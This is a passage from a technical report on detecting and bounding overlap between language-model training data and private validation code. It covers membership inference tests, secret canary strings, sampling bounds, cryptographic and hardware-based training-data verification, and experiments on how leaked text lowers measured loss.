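Researchers who test these methods on large models need text the models have not seen, and they usually take text published after the training cutoff. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reviews several critiques of this practice. Researchers have reported AUCs of around 0.8 for membership tests on such collections, but newer text also differs from older text in topic and style. In controlled comparisons, the same kinds of test often barely beat guessing. One of the critiques is *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models*, by Das, Zhang and Tramèr. A blind baseline is a classifier that does not use the model. If it can tell the older and newer text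 apart, for example from dates in the text, then a membership test's success at separating them is not evidence that the test detects training.

Tests on code have the same weakness. Li, Liu and colleagues collected 9,000 functions, taking the seen ones from sources like The Stack and the unseen ones from popular GitHub repositories created after 1 January 2024. The newer repositories probably use newer libraries and language features, and some will contain old code. Zawalski and colleagues also chose their unseen datasets by date. Their best evidence is therefore a separate experiment, where they fine-tuned models on particular datasets and the CoDeC scores rose above 90% each time.

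Hayes and colleagues avoided the date problem by training more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web documents. They then ran the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known tests. For each document, LiRA compares the tested model's loss with the losses of reference models that trained on the document and of reference models that didn't, to see which group it fits better.

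With 128 reference models and one pass over the usual amount of data, LiRA's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on the size of the model. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Changing only the random seed of the training run could flip the verdict on many documents. More passes made detection easier, and the AUC for one model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

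Hayes and colleagues regard these results as an upper limit on what weaker tests could achieve in this setting. The limit may not apply to current models, since the largest model they tested was about a thousandth of the size of Kimi K2. It also applies mainly to text that appears once in training. Microsoft AI made 2.2 passes through its code data on average when training its model, and a library that thousands of repositories have copied could appear far more often.

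*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, fell from near-perfect to much lower levels when the researchers tested well-regularised models and assumed realistic, unequal shares of seen and unseen data. The examples it flagged most confidently also changed from run to run. LiRA still ranked examples usefully, so the researchers recommend it for ranking and not for picking out a small set of definite members.

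### Why private code is a hard case

A developer expects the model to have seen few or none of the validation files in training, so the shares of seen and unseen files are unequal. Suppose, for illustration, that a test flags 5% of seen files and 1% of unseen files, and the developer runs it on 1,000 files.

| Files actually seen | Expected flags on seen files | Expected flags on unseen files | Total |
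|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 500 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

If the model had seen a tenth of the files, the developer would expect 14 flags instead of 10. The number of flags on 1,000 unseen files has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1$, so chance alone would produce 14 or more about one time in seven. Even if the developer knew that a tenth of the files had leaked, about nine of the 14 flags would be on files the model had not seen.

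A larger validation set reduces the role of luck. With about 4,300 files, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a leak of this size at the usual 5% significance level. With 100,000 files, the expected numbers would be 1,000 and 1,400, which are too far apart to confuse.

But this works only if the developer knows the 1% rate precisely. If the test flags 1.4% of unseen files in this codebase, 100,000 unseen files will also produce 1,400 flags, and collecting more files won't help. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the code. Conventional or AI-written code can have a low loss without any leak, and unusual internal names might keep the loss high on a file that the model saw once. A rate measured on public Java files could easily be wrong by half a percentage point for a company's TypeScript.

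The best way to measure the rate is with code the model can't have seen but that resembles the rest, such as files the same engineers wrote after the training cutoff. This brings back some of the date problem, though keeping the repository and the authors the same should reduce it. It would also help to compare the flag rates of several models on the same files, as Zawalski and colleagues suggest for CoDeC. The opposite control, private files the model has definitely seen, is harder to get because the examiner would have to train a model on them. A developer testing its own model could do that, but searching its training data would be simpler and more reliable.

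### Planted marker strings

A *canary* is a random string planted in a text to check later whether a model has learned it. Canaries avoid the problem of the unknown false-alarm rate, because we can calculate how hard a random string is to predict.

Suppose a company puts a string of 32 random hexadecimal characters in its private code. There are $2^{128}$ such strings, so a model that has never seen this one should need about 128 bits to encode it, or 4 bits per character. Now suppose a model needs only 60 bits, which means that it gives the string a probability of $2^{-60}$. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to at most 1, so no more than $2^{60}$ of them can be that probable. The chance that the company happened to pick one of these is at most

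$$\frac{2^{60}}{2^{128}} = 2^{-68}$$

This is true for any model and any style of code, so the test needs no reference model. The examiner has to score the string's first occurrence in the model's context window, because the model can copy later ones. The company should also delete its canaries before measuring the loss on the code. In the earlier example of a 12,000-byte file whose loss is 3,000 bits, one canary would add about 4% to the loss.

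A company could put a different canary in each copy of its code, for example in the code it sends to each outside supplier. If testing showed that a model had memorized one of them, the company would also know which copy had leaked.

Benchmark makers use canaries differently. They publish one fixed string and put it in every test file, so that model developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. This works only if the developers cooperate, and *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* lists canary strings among the partial attempts to deal with contamination. A model may also learn a published string from web pages that discuss it, so a company should keep its own canaries secret.

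A positive result from a secret canary is very strong evidence of a leak, but a negative result is weak evidence against one. A model may not remember a string it trained on once. Hayes and colleagues estimated that it would take about 230,000 attempts to get the model to reproduce even the easiest of the training documents that LiRA had identified correctly. A leaked copy may also have lost its canary if someone stripped the comments or copied only part of a file, so a string constant in working code is a safer place for it than a comment.

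Canaries can detect leaks of private code, but not overlap from public libraries that engineers copied into it, because the public originals contain no canaries.

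## What can be proved about non-overlap

A secret canary can prove that private code leaked. A company that reports a loss needs to prove the opposite, and most such claims rest on a short argument:

- The validation code is private.
- AI developers don't collect private code.
- So the model has not seen the validation code.

Cursor relies on this argument for the three models it compared, and Microsoft AI relies on it for other developers' scores on YOLO.

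### Where the argument fails

The argument works only if "private" means the same thing in both premises. A company calls its code private because outsiders can't open the repository. But a crawler will miss the code only if the same text exists nowhere else. Each of the routes of overlap described earlier breaks one of the premises:

| How the overlap arose | Premise that fails | Record that would repair the argument |
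|---|---|---|
| Engineers copied in a public library, or a common tool generated the file | The code is private | A list of third-party and generated files, so that the company can leave them out |
| The company published the project, or the repository was public for a time | The code is private | The repository's visibility history and a dated snapshot of what was public |
| Someone leaked the code | The code is private | Access logs showing who downloaded the repository, and when |
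| An engineer sent the code to a coding assistant | Developers don't collect private code | Logs of the requests and the terms of each account |
| The model's developer owns the code, or got it under an agreement | Developers don't collect private code | A manifest of the training files, with a hash of each |

The last row is a realistic case. Microsoft AI says it used no private customer data for pretraining, except where users had opted in or an agreement covered the use. It also bought datasets from other companies and doesn't disclose the full list. It is confident that its private tests are "not found elsewhere on the web", but the web is only one source of training data. Microsoft AI could search the data it had bought, but not any data DeepSeek or Moonshot had bought.

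Most of these records can each rule out only one route into the training data, and some do even that imperfectly. An access log shows that an employee downloaded the repository but not what the employee did with it. A manifest of training files is much better evidence because it would reveal an exact copy however the copy got there, but a company testing someone else's model is unlikely to get one.

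### What a complete search can prove

A developer with access to all the training data can determine with certainty whether it shares any run of 13 or more tokens with the validation code. The data is finite, so a program can compare every 13-token run in one with every 13-token run in the other. If none match, the two share no longer run either, since any longer run would contain a 13-token run.

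Hardly any real codebase would pass this test, because licence notices and standard imports would match the training data. The developer could delete the matching passages and claim non-overlap for the remaining code. But that code would be less conventional than the original, so its loss would probably be higher.

A check that finds no overlap doesn't rule out copying. If someone changes every 13th token of a file, under 8% of the text, no 13-token run stays intact. A developer can prove that the validation set and the training data share no runs of a given length, or that no pair of files exceeds a given Jaccard similarity, but has to choose the length or threshold first.

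Semantic duplicates have no agreed definition, so a developer cannot prove that there are none. Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for whether two programs behave identically. A developer can report that no pair scored above a given threshold with a given embedding model. That is useful evidence, but another model or threshold might give a different answer.

### Searching a sample of the files

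Some searches are too slow to run on every file, especially if a person has to inspect the results. A random sample can still limit how much overlap there is. Suppose a share $p$ of the validation files have copies in the training data, and the search finds a copy with probability $d$ when there is one. The probability of searching $n$ random files and finding nothing is

$$(1 - dp)^n$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

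$$p = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d} \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

| Files searched, with no copy found | Bound if the search finds every copy | Bound if it finds 60% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the codebase. With 300 clean files, the overlapping share is below about 1% whether the repository has 5,000 files or 500,000. If the search finds one copy among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, assuming it misses no others.

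Sampling files would make it much more practical to search the full-text indexes described earlier. Searching for the 50-character string that starts at each word, at one search a second, would take about three months for a whole 50-megabyte codebase but less than a week for 300 files of 10 kilobytes each.

One weakness of the bound is that it counts files, while the loss adds up over tokens, and vendored libraries can be very large. Drawing files with probability proportional to their size fixes this, because the bound then applies to the share of the text that is in copied files.

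To estimate the detection rate, a developer can plant edited copies of some files in part of the training data and count how many the search finds. If it finds 30 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 47%, which raises the bound for 300 files from 1.7% to 2.1%. If the planted copies had only small edits, the result doesn't show how well the search detects heavily rewritten ones.

A 1% bound on overlap may not be low enough, because MAI-Base-1 beat Kimi K2 by only 1.5% on YOLO. If a model could predict copied text with almost no loss, an overlap of 1.5% would be enough to create that gap. A developer who wants to rule this out should search thousands of files.

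### Code written after the cutoff

A model cannot have trained on a file that didn't exist when it was trained. Dates are therefore attractive as evidence, particularly for outsiders, who can use them without access to the training data.

The first difficulty is that a model can have several cutoffs. Microsoft AI gives four for its training data:

| Source | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub code | June 2025 |
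| Web pages | September 2025 |
| PDFs from the web | December 2025 |
| Books and journals | March 2026 |

Code from August 2025 is too new for the GitHub data, but it could have appeared on a web page that month. A developer relying on dates alone should therefore use the latest cutoff, March 2026. Microsoft AI published its report in June 2026, so this leaves only a few months of new code. The cutoffs cover only pretraining sources, and later stages of training may use newer text. When one company continues training another's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, both companies' cutoffs matter.

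When a model's weights can be downloaded, a company can use its download date instead of trusting the developer's stated cutoffs. If it saves a copy on 1 May, nothing its engineers write from 2 May onwards can have affected the weights. Cursor could have scored its three candidates on code written after it had downloaded all of them, although it might have had to wait a while for enough code.

Timestamps can be wrong too. Git takes the time of each commit from the engineer's own computer, whose clock may be inaccurate, as *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023) points out. Rebasing, which reapplies old commits on top of newer ones, changes the timestamps of all the reapplied commits, according to *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022). A patch from 2019 can therefore carry a date from 2026.

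A company can avoid depending on unreliable timestamps by taking a snapshot of the whole repository on the day it downloads the weights. If it publishes a hash of the snapshot, it can later prove that it hasn't altered the contents. It can then take its validation code from lines that are in the current repository but not in the snapshot.

Even lines added after the snapshot may not be new, since an engineer may have copied in an old library. Moving a function into a new file makes old code look new, though comparing the file with the whole snapshot will catch this. Code that an assistant reproduced from memory will also look new. The date therefore proves that the model didn't train on this file, but finding older copies of its text still requires a search.

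### Checking without seeing the data

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) proposes that whoever holds the training data should search it and publish the overlap for each test item. This works well for public benchmarks. To do the same with its private code, Cursor would have to send its monorepo to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu and trust them to report the results honestly. Some cryptographic methods can avoid this.

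**Hashed commitments.** A developer hashes every training file, sorts the hashes, and then hashes them together in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. The developer publishes this hash, the root of a *Merkle tree*, before training. Changing any file would change the root. To show that a particular file isn't on the list, the developer reveals the two neighbouring hashes that the file's hash would fall between. For a billion files, linking each neighbour to the root takes about 30 more hashes. The code's owner sends only hashes, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the code from them unless they can guess it.

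The check needs few resources, but it covers only exact copies of whole files. The developer could hash every run of 50 tokens instead, but the hashes for a 30-trillion-token dataset would take up roughly a petabyte. An auditor also has to confirm that the list is sorted, since the developer could otherwise hide a hash out of order.

**Private set intersection.** This technique lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the others. One classic version uses the fact that raising a number to the power $a$ and then $b$ gives the same result as $b$ and then $a$:

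1. The code's owner turns each fragment $x$ into a number $H(x)$, raises it to a secret power $a$, and sends the results to the developer.
2. The developer raises them to its own secret power $b$ and returns them in the same order.
3. The developer also sends $H(y)^b$ for every fragment $y$ of its training data.
4. The owner raises these to the power $a$ and looks for matches, since $H(x)^{ab} = H(y)^{ba}$ when $x$ and $y$ are the same.

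All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which makes it infeasible to recover the secret exponents. The owner learns which of its fragments are in the training data, and the developer learns only how many fragments the owner has.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models* (2024) addresses a similar problem, removing duplicate text that several parties hold, and cites earlier work on private set intersection for sets of a billion elements. Training data is much larger. If a developer used winnowing to keep one fragment in 25, a 30-trillion-token dataset would leave 1.2 trillion fragments. At 32 bytes each, the list in step 3 would take 38 terabytes. That is affordable for a large company, but the method finds only exact matches between fragments.

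**Secure hardware.** A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter its data. It can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it is running. Both parties could send encrypted data to such an environment, which would run an agreed search and release only the number of copies it found. Unlike private set intersection, the search could use MinHash, embeddings or any other method.

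Searching for overlap inside secure hardware would probably take little longer than an ordinary search. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe such hardware as fast but dependent on trust in the chip's maker. Training a model inside it is harder. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that most widely available versions run on ordinary processors, which are too slow for training large models. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording where a model's data came from, leaves coordinating secure hardware across several training machines to future work.

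*TRUCE* (2024) applies similar ideas to benchmarks, so that a developer can't see the test used to score its model. This would also help with private code, because scoring a closed model normally means sending the code to the model's developer.

None of these methods can prove that the developer supplied its real training data. A developer could leave overlapping files off the list and train on them anyway. Ruling this out requires proof that the developer trained the model on the listed data and nothing else.

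### Proving what went into a training run

Tests on the finished model can't prove that the held-out code was absent from its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that a convincing test needs a known false-positive rate. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the text, which is too expensive for a large model. Proving that a model did *not* train on a text is even harder, because the model may have trained on it and forgotten it.

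A log of the training run is more direct evidence, but a developer might fake it. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the developer adjusts the weights slightly. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that different batches can produce nearly the same adjustment, so a log could list data that the developer never used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) used this idea to build logs that omit a chosen data point.

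*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) disputes that data forging is a practical threat. It found that existing forgeries are easy to detect because the substitute batches don't reproduce the original weight updates closely enough. Better forgeries may be possible, so it is safer to make developers commit to their data before training starts.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers commit to their training data by hashing it and using the result as the random seed that sets the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of the dataset would change the whole order, so a developer can't quietly remove files from its record of the training data afterwards.

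The verifier then checks that the saved checkpoints match this order. Choi and colleagues found that a model's loss on a piece of training text is unusually low just after it trains on that text, and then gradually rises again. If the order is genuine, the loss on each segment of data should dip at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. The verifier can also rerun training on suspicious segments. Without the reruns, the checks use about 1.3% of the compute used for training.

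Choi and colleagues' method would probably miss a leak of validation code. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 8.8 billion tokens and secretly added GitHub code amounting to 5% of one of the 18 segments, or about 25 million tokens. The memorisation test didn't detect the addition, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and rerunning the segment revealed it. A 50-megabyte codebase is about 12.5 million tokens, and modern training runs are thousands of times larger than theirs. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can escape detection. The verifier also needs access to the training data and weights, and the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

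*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead records every training step. As the model trains, a program on the developer's machines writes a signed chain of records, each containing hashes of the batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. The program reruns a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change in the weights. It also hashes every run of $L$ tokens in each batch, so an outsider can later ask whether a passage was in the training data.

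This is close to what an owner of private code needs. If validation files got into the training data by accident, their hashes would be in the record, and the owner could find them. But a dishonest developer could train on undeclared text. Training on 12.5 million undeclared tokens would take about 25 steps at the batch size that Choi and colleagues used. If 1% of steps were checked, the chance of catching at least one of those 25 would be $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%. The chance would reach 95% at about 300 undeclared steps.

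Liu and Sharma measured a slowdown of at most 19% and a memory increase of at most 11% for a model with 2 billion parameters on two graphics processors. Nobody knows how the method would perform on a model with a trillion parameters. The method assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines and relies on obfuscation for protection. It can miss an edited copy if no run of $L$ tokens survives. When a run starts from someone else's weights, the record covers only the additional training, so for Composer 2 it would not show what Moonshot had used.

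**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. They don't require trust in a chip maker or a hidden program, but they are extremely slow. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times longer than the step itself.

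Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose avoiding most of this cost by proving only random samples (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). The developer would publish a Merkle root of the dataset before training and roots of its intermediate results during training, and an auditor would then pick entries to check. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a large training run, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as MAI-Base-1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

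*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove a model's loss on a text. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves what loss those weights give on it. This stops the developer from tuning the model to the text after seeing it, but it doesn't show whether the text was already in the training data.

For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on a 512-token sequence took 131 seconds. At that speed, a 50-megabyte codebase would take about 37 days on one graphics processor, so an auditor would probably use a sample. The developer also has to see the text, so the owner's private code could end up in the training data for the developer's next model.

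## Experiments on what overlap does to the loss

A company can rarely prove that the training data contained none of its validation code, so it needs to know how much an undetected overlap could change the measured loss. Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer, but the rest depends on how much better a model predicts code it has seen, which researchers have measured in several ways.

### The mixture formula

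Suppose a model saw a share $p$ of the validation code in training, counted in bytes. Let $L_s$ be its loss on the seen part and $L_u$ its loss on the unseen part, both in bits per byte. If the code has $B$ bytes, the total loss is $(1-p)B L_u + pB L_s$ bits. Dividing by $B$ gives the measured loss:

$$L = (1-p)\,L_u + p\,L_s$$

Suppose a model's loss is 0.25 bits per byte on unseen code, about what current models score on Microsoft AI's YOLO, and 0.05 on seen code. With a 5% overlap, the average loss is then $0.95 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.24$ bits per byte.

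An overlap of 2% would lower the loss by 0.004, to 0.246, which equals the gap between MAI-Base-1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on YOLO. This calculation is not evidence that either model had seen any of YOLO. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek V4 Pro is the larger model, and it also leads by similar margins on the vendors' tests.

The formula also sets a limit. The relative drop in the loss is

$$\frac{L_u - L}{L_u} = p\left(1 - \frac{L_s}{L_u}\right)$$

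Since $L_s$ can't be negative, an overlap of 5% can't lower the loss by more than 5%. On Cursor's monorepo, DeepSeek V3.2's loss was 15% below Kimi K2.5's. For overlap alone to explain this, DeepSeek would have had to train on at least 15% of Cursor's private code, which is hard to believe.

The limit assumes that training on some of the files doesn't help with the others. In a monorepo it might, because a model that had seen 15% of the files would have learned many of the names used in the rest. Choosing $L_u$ also needs care, because copied files are often licence texts, settings or generated code, which are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. The true effect of the overlap is $p$ times the difference between the model's loss on the copied files and the loss it would have had on those same files without seeing them.

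### How much cheaper seen text is

Allamanis, whose counts of duplicated code appear earlier, also trained language models on the code and measured their perplexity. Allamanis used a simple neural network that predicts each token from a fixed number of preceding tokens, and trained it on a public collection of JavaScript files. He split the files at random, so roughly 24% of the test files had a near duplicate in the training set. Then he scored the same models on the test set with and without those files:

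| Measure | With duplicates | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Perplexity, identifiers only | 55.4 | 76.1 |
| Next token guessed correctly | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Next identifier guessed correctly | 17.7% | 8.6% |

His paper is best known for the claim that duplication can inflate results by up to 100%. The last row shows an inflation of that size, but in accuracy on identifiers (the names that programmers choose). The duplicates lowered the loss by only 10%, from 3.23 to 2.91 bits per token (perplexities of 9.4 and 7.5).

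Putting these numbers into the mixture formula gives a loss of about 1.9 bits per token on the seen files, or 58% of the loss on unseen ones. This is a rough estimate because the 24% is a share of files, not tokens. The loss on identifiers fell by 0.46 bits per token, versus 0.33 for all tokens. That makes sense, since a model can often work out the next bracket from the rules of the language but has to remember or guess a name.

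Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, measured the same thing on English text. They evaluated three existing models separately on validation text that had a near duplicate in the training set and validation text that had none. LM1B consists of single sentences from news commentary, and RealNews of whole news articles. The last column, which is not from their paper, applies the mixture formula to the duplicated and unique columns, using their figures for the share of validation examples with a duplicate (4.9% for LM1B and 14.4% for RealNews).

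| Model and dataset | Perplexity, duplicated text | Perplexity, unique text | Perplexity, whole set | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, LM1B | 10.11 | 23.58 | 21.77 | 22.6 |
| GROVER-Base, RealNews | 13.77 | 15.73 | 15.44 | 15.4 |
| GROVER-XL, RealNews | 7.68 | 9.45 | 9.15 | 9.2 |

One has to convert the perplexities to losses before mixing them, then convert the result back. The formula works well for both GROVER models. For Transformer-XL to match, the duplicates would have to make up about 9% of the tokens. That is plausible, since Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier count that put the overlap in LM1B at 13%.

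Transformer-XL's perplexity on the duplicated sentences is less than half that on the unique ones, but its loss is only 27% lower. The loss is 9% lower for GROVER-XL and 5% lower for GROVER-Base. Even these figures may overstate the effect of exposure, because the duplicated articles could simply be easier to predict.

To check this, the researchers trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on a web dataset called C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it. All the models did about equally well on validation text without duplicates. On validation text that had duplicates in the original training set, the models trained on deduplicated data did significantly worse than the model trained on the original. Seeing the duplicates in training therefore accounts for at least part of the difference. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), deduplicating the training data similarly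 raised the loss on ordinary C4 validation text for small models trained on 100 million tokens.

These measurements provide a better-grounded value than the invented 0.05 bits per byte. If the loss on unseen code is 0.25, how much overlap would lower the measured loss by 0.004?

| Basis for the estimate | Seen loss as a share of unseen loss | Overlap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values above | 20% | 2% |
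| Allamanis, JavaScript | 58% | 4% |
| Lee and colleagues, Transformer-XL | 73% | 6% |
| Lee and colleagues, GROVER-XL | 91% | 17% |
| Lee and colleagues, GROVER-Base | 95% | 33% |

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and larger models memorise more. The range is still a reason not to assume that a model predicts all of its training data almost perfectly.

### Why other experiments disagree

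Most experiments on leaked code measure how well a model performs a task, and their results seem to conflict.

*On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* reports that between 13% and 23% of the examples in three datasets commonly used for fine-tuning also occurred in CodeSearchNet, a dataset of functions that many code models train on first. The researchers made two pretraining sets, both starting with the same 100,000 functions from CodeSearchNet. They added 29,000 functions that overlapped with the fine-tuning datasets to one set, and 29,000 that did not to the other. They pretrained a "leaky" model on the first set and a "non-leaky" model on the second, fine-tuned both in the same way, and tested them on the leaked examples.

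With ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every weight, the leak made little difference. On Java to C# translation, the leaky model scored 87.56 and the clean one 87.41 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of tokens an answer shares with a reference answer. The difference was statistically significant in only two of four tasks. With *prefix tuning*, which leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a few added vectors, the leaky model scored 70.02 on translation and the clean one 58.77. A likely explanation is that full fine-tuning overwrites much of what the model memorized from the leaked examples.

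In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which part of a test example leaks. They distinguished four cases: the model saw only the question, only the answer, both but in separate places, or both together. They pretrained small models from scratch, with and without the leaked examples. For two larger models, LLaMA-33B and StarCoder, they compared examples from the published training data with versions in which they had renamed the functions and variables.

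| What the larger models had seen | Change in score compared with the renamed version |
|---|---|
| Question only | −4.0% to +3.4% |
| Answer only | −9.2% to +1.3% |
| Both, separately | −7.6% to +4.7% |
| Both together, code generation | +5.6% to +21.8% |
| Both together, code summaries | +6.5% to +18.4% |

Only examples that had leaked as pairs raised the scores significantly, and even those gave the small models no significant gain after full fine-tuning. Without the fine-tuning, a small GPT-2 model that had seen the pairs scored 34.8 on Java-to-C# translation, compared with 21.0 for the clean model.

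Yang and colleagues describe their significance tests as two-sided, which should detect losses as well as gains. But in one comparison LLaMA scored 24.80 on the leaked examples and 26.54 on the renamed ones, with almost no variation between runs, and the reported p-value is 1.000. That p-value is only possible if the test was one-sided and could detect only gains, so "no significant effect" should be read as "no significant gain".

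Then there is the work by Spiesberger and colleagues on semantic duplicates. Besides searching Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on rewritten versions of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The largest gain, 22 percentage points, was on MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories and contains no code. Accuracy there rose from 66.0% to 87.9%, even on the half that the model had not trained on. For the MBPP programming exercises the gains were smaller:

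| Training on half of MBPP | Accuracy on that half | Accuracy on the other half | Accuracy on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% (whole benchmark) | 46.4% (whole benchmark) | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on exact copies of exercises mostly taught the model the answers to those exercises. Semantic duplicates helped about as much with other exercises, and with HumanEval, as with the ones they duplicated, so part of the gain seems to come from learning about programming in general. The baseline was already contaminated, because Olmo 3's training data contained a semantic duplicate of every MBPP exercise.

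These results are compatible because the studies differ in what leaked, when it leaked and what the researchers measured. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned directly on the duplicates, with a stronger model's worked reasoning attached, and tested the model immediately afterwards. The models in the CodeSearchNet study and the small models of Yang and colleagues went through a long period of fine-tuning between the leak and the test.

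| Experiment | What leaked | Training between the leak and the test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allamanis | Near-duplicate files | None | Loss (as perplexity) and accuracy |
| Lee and colleagues | Near-duplicate web pages, articles and sentences | None | Loss (as perplexity) |
| CodeSearchNet study | Functions | Fine-tuning on the task | Similarity to a reference answer, search ranking |
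| Yang and colleagues, small models | Questions, answers or both | Fine-tuning on the task | Similarity to a reference answer |
| Yang and colleagues, larger models | Questions, answers or both | None | Similarity to a reference answer |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Exact copies and rewritten problems | None | Accuracy |

Only the first two experiments measure loss, so the reassuring results do not carry over to it. In the case where only the answer had leaked, StarCoder had trained on a C# function, but the test gave it a Java version that the researchers had written themselves, so the prompt contained no cue for recalling the C# text. A loss measurement scores the model's prediction of each token given the file's actual preceding text, which is the best possible cue if the model remembers the file at all. So a leaked validation file, which is also an answer without a question, can lower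 the loss even if it would not improve a translation score.

Semantic duplicates, by contrast, can raise accuracy a lot but should lower the loss much less, because the loss depends on the exact text.

### Planting copies in the training data

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure most cleanly by inserting chosen texts into the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. They planted book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies and test questions, and randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the choice was random, the texts that appear 0 times are of the same kind as the rest, which removes the problem of duplicated text being easier to predict.

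For the Wikipedia passages, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens had a detectably lower loss after four copies. A stricter test, which required the model to continue a passage word for word, showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. Loss is therefore the more sensitive measure, so a company can't rule out an effect on the loss by showing that a model fails to recite its code.

Other results from Wei and colleagues bear on how low $L_s$ can get:

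- The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion.
- The 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model to show a measurable effect.
- When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not remember them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it remembered more than if they had been spread throughout.

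Frontier models are bigger and train on more tokens, so the first two effects work against each other, and nobody has published a planted-copy experiment at that scale with private code. The third result is also in dispute. *Apertus* (2025) reports a similar experiment with books, using an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model retained the books planted in the first 9 trillion tokens better than those planted between 9 and 12 trillion. The two experiments may not contradict each other, because that comparison covers only the 5% of passages the model retained best, and the training method was designed to discourage memorisation. Still, it would be unwise to count on a model forgetting an early leak.

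Deduplication has limits here too. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplicating the training data reduced memorisation of text that had originally appeared up to about 100 times, but not of text that had appeared more often. This is probably because slightly different copies survive the filter. A popular JavaScript library appears that often, and in slightly different copies.

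So "seen" code covers a wide range, from a file that leaked once to a library that the model has met in thousands of versions. The formula extends easily, with a separate share and loss for each group. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a codebase consists of 95% unseen code at 0.25 bits per byte, 3% popular libraries at 0.02 and 2% private files that leaked once and now cost 0.24:

$$0.95 \times 0.25 + 0.03 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.24 = 0.2429$$

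The libraries account for 0.0069 of the total 0.0071 drop in loss, and the leaked files for 0.0002. This overstates the libraries' effect, because even a model that had never seen them would have a loss below 0.25 on them. Companies worry most about leaks, but vendored code could easily lower the loss more, and it is much easier to find and delete.

### What overlap does to a scaling-law fit

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on its codebase from much smaller runs, and the forecast was accurate. Whether this tells us anything about overlap depends on how the loss on seen code changes with compute. Suppose seen and unseen code follow scaling laws with the same exponent $b$:

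$$L_u = a_u C^b + c_u \qquad L_s = a_s C^b + c_s$$

Then the mixture is

$$L = \big[(1-p)a_u + p\,a_s\big]\,C^b + \big[(1-p)c_u + p\,c_s\big]$$

This is a scaling law of the same form with different constants. The small runs and the large run would all fit it perfectly, so an accurate forecast can't rule out an overlap of this kind, whatever its size.

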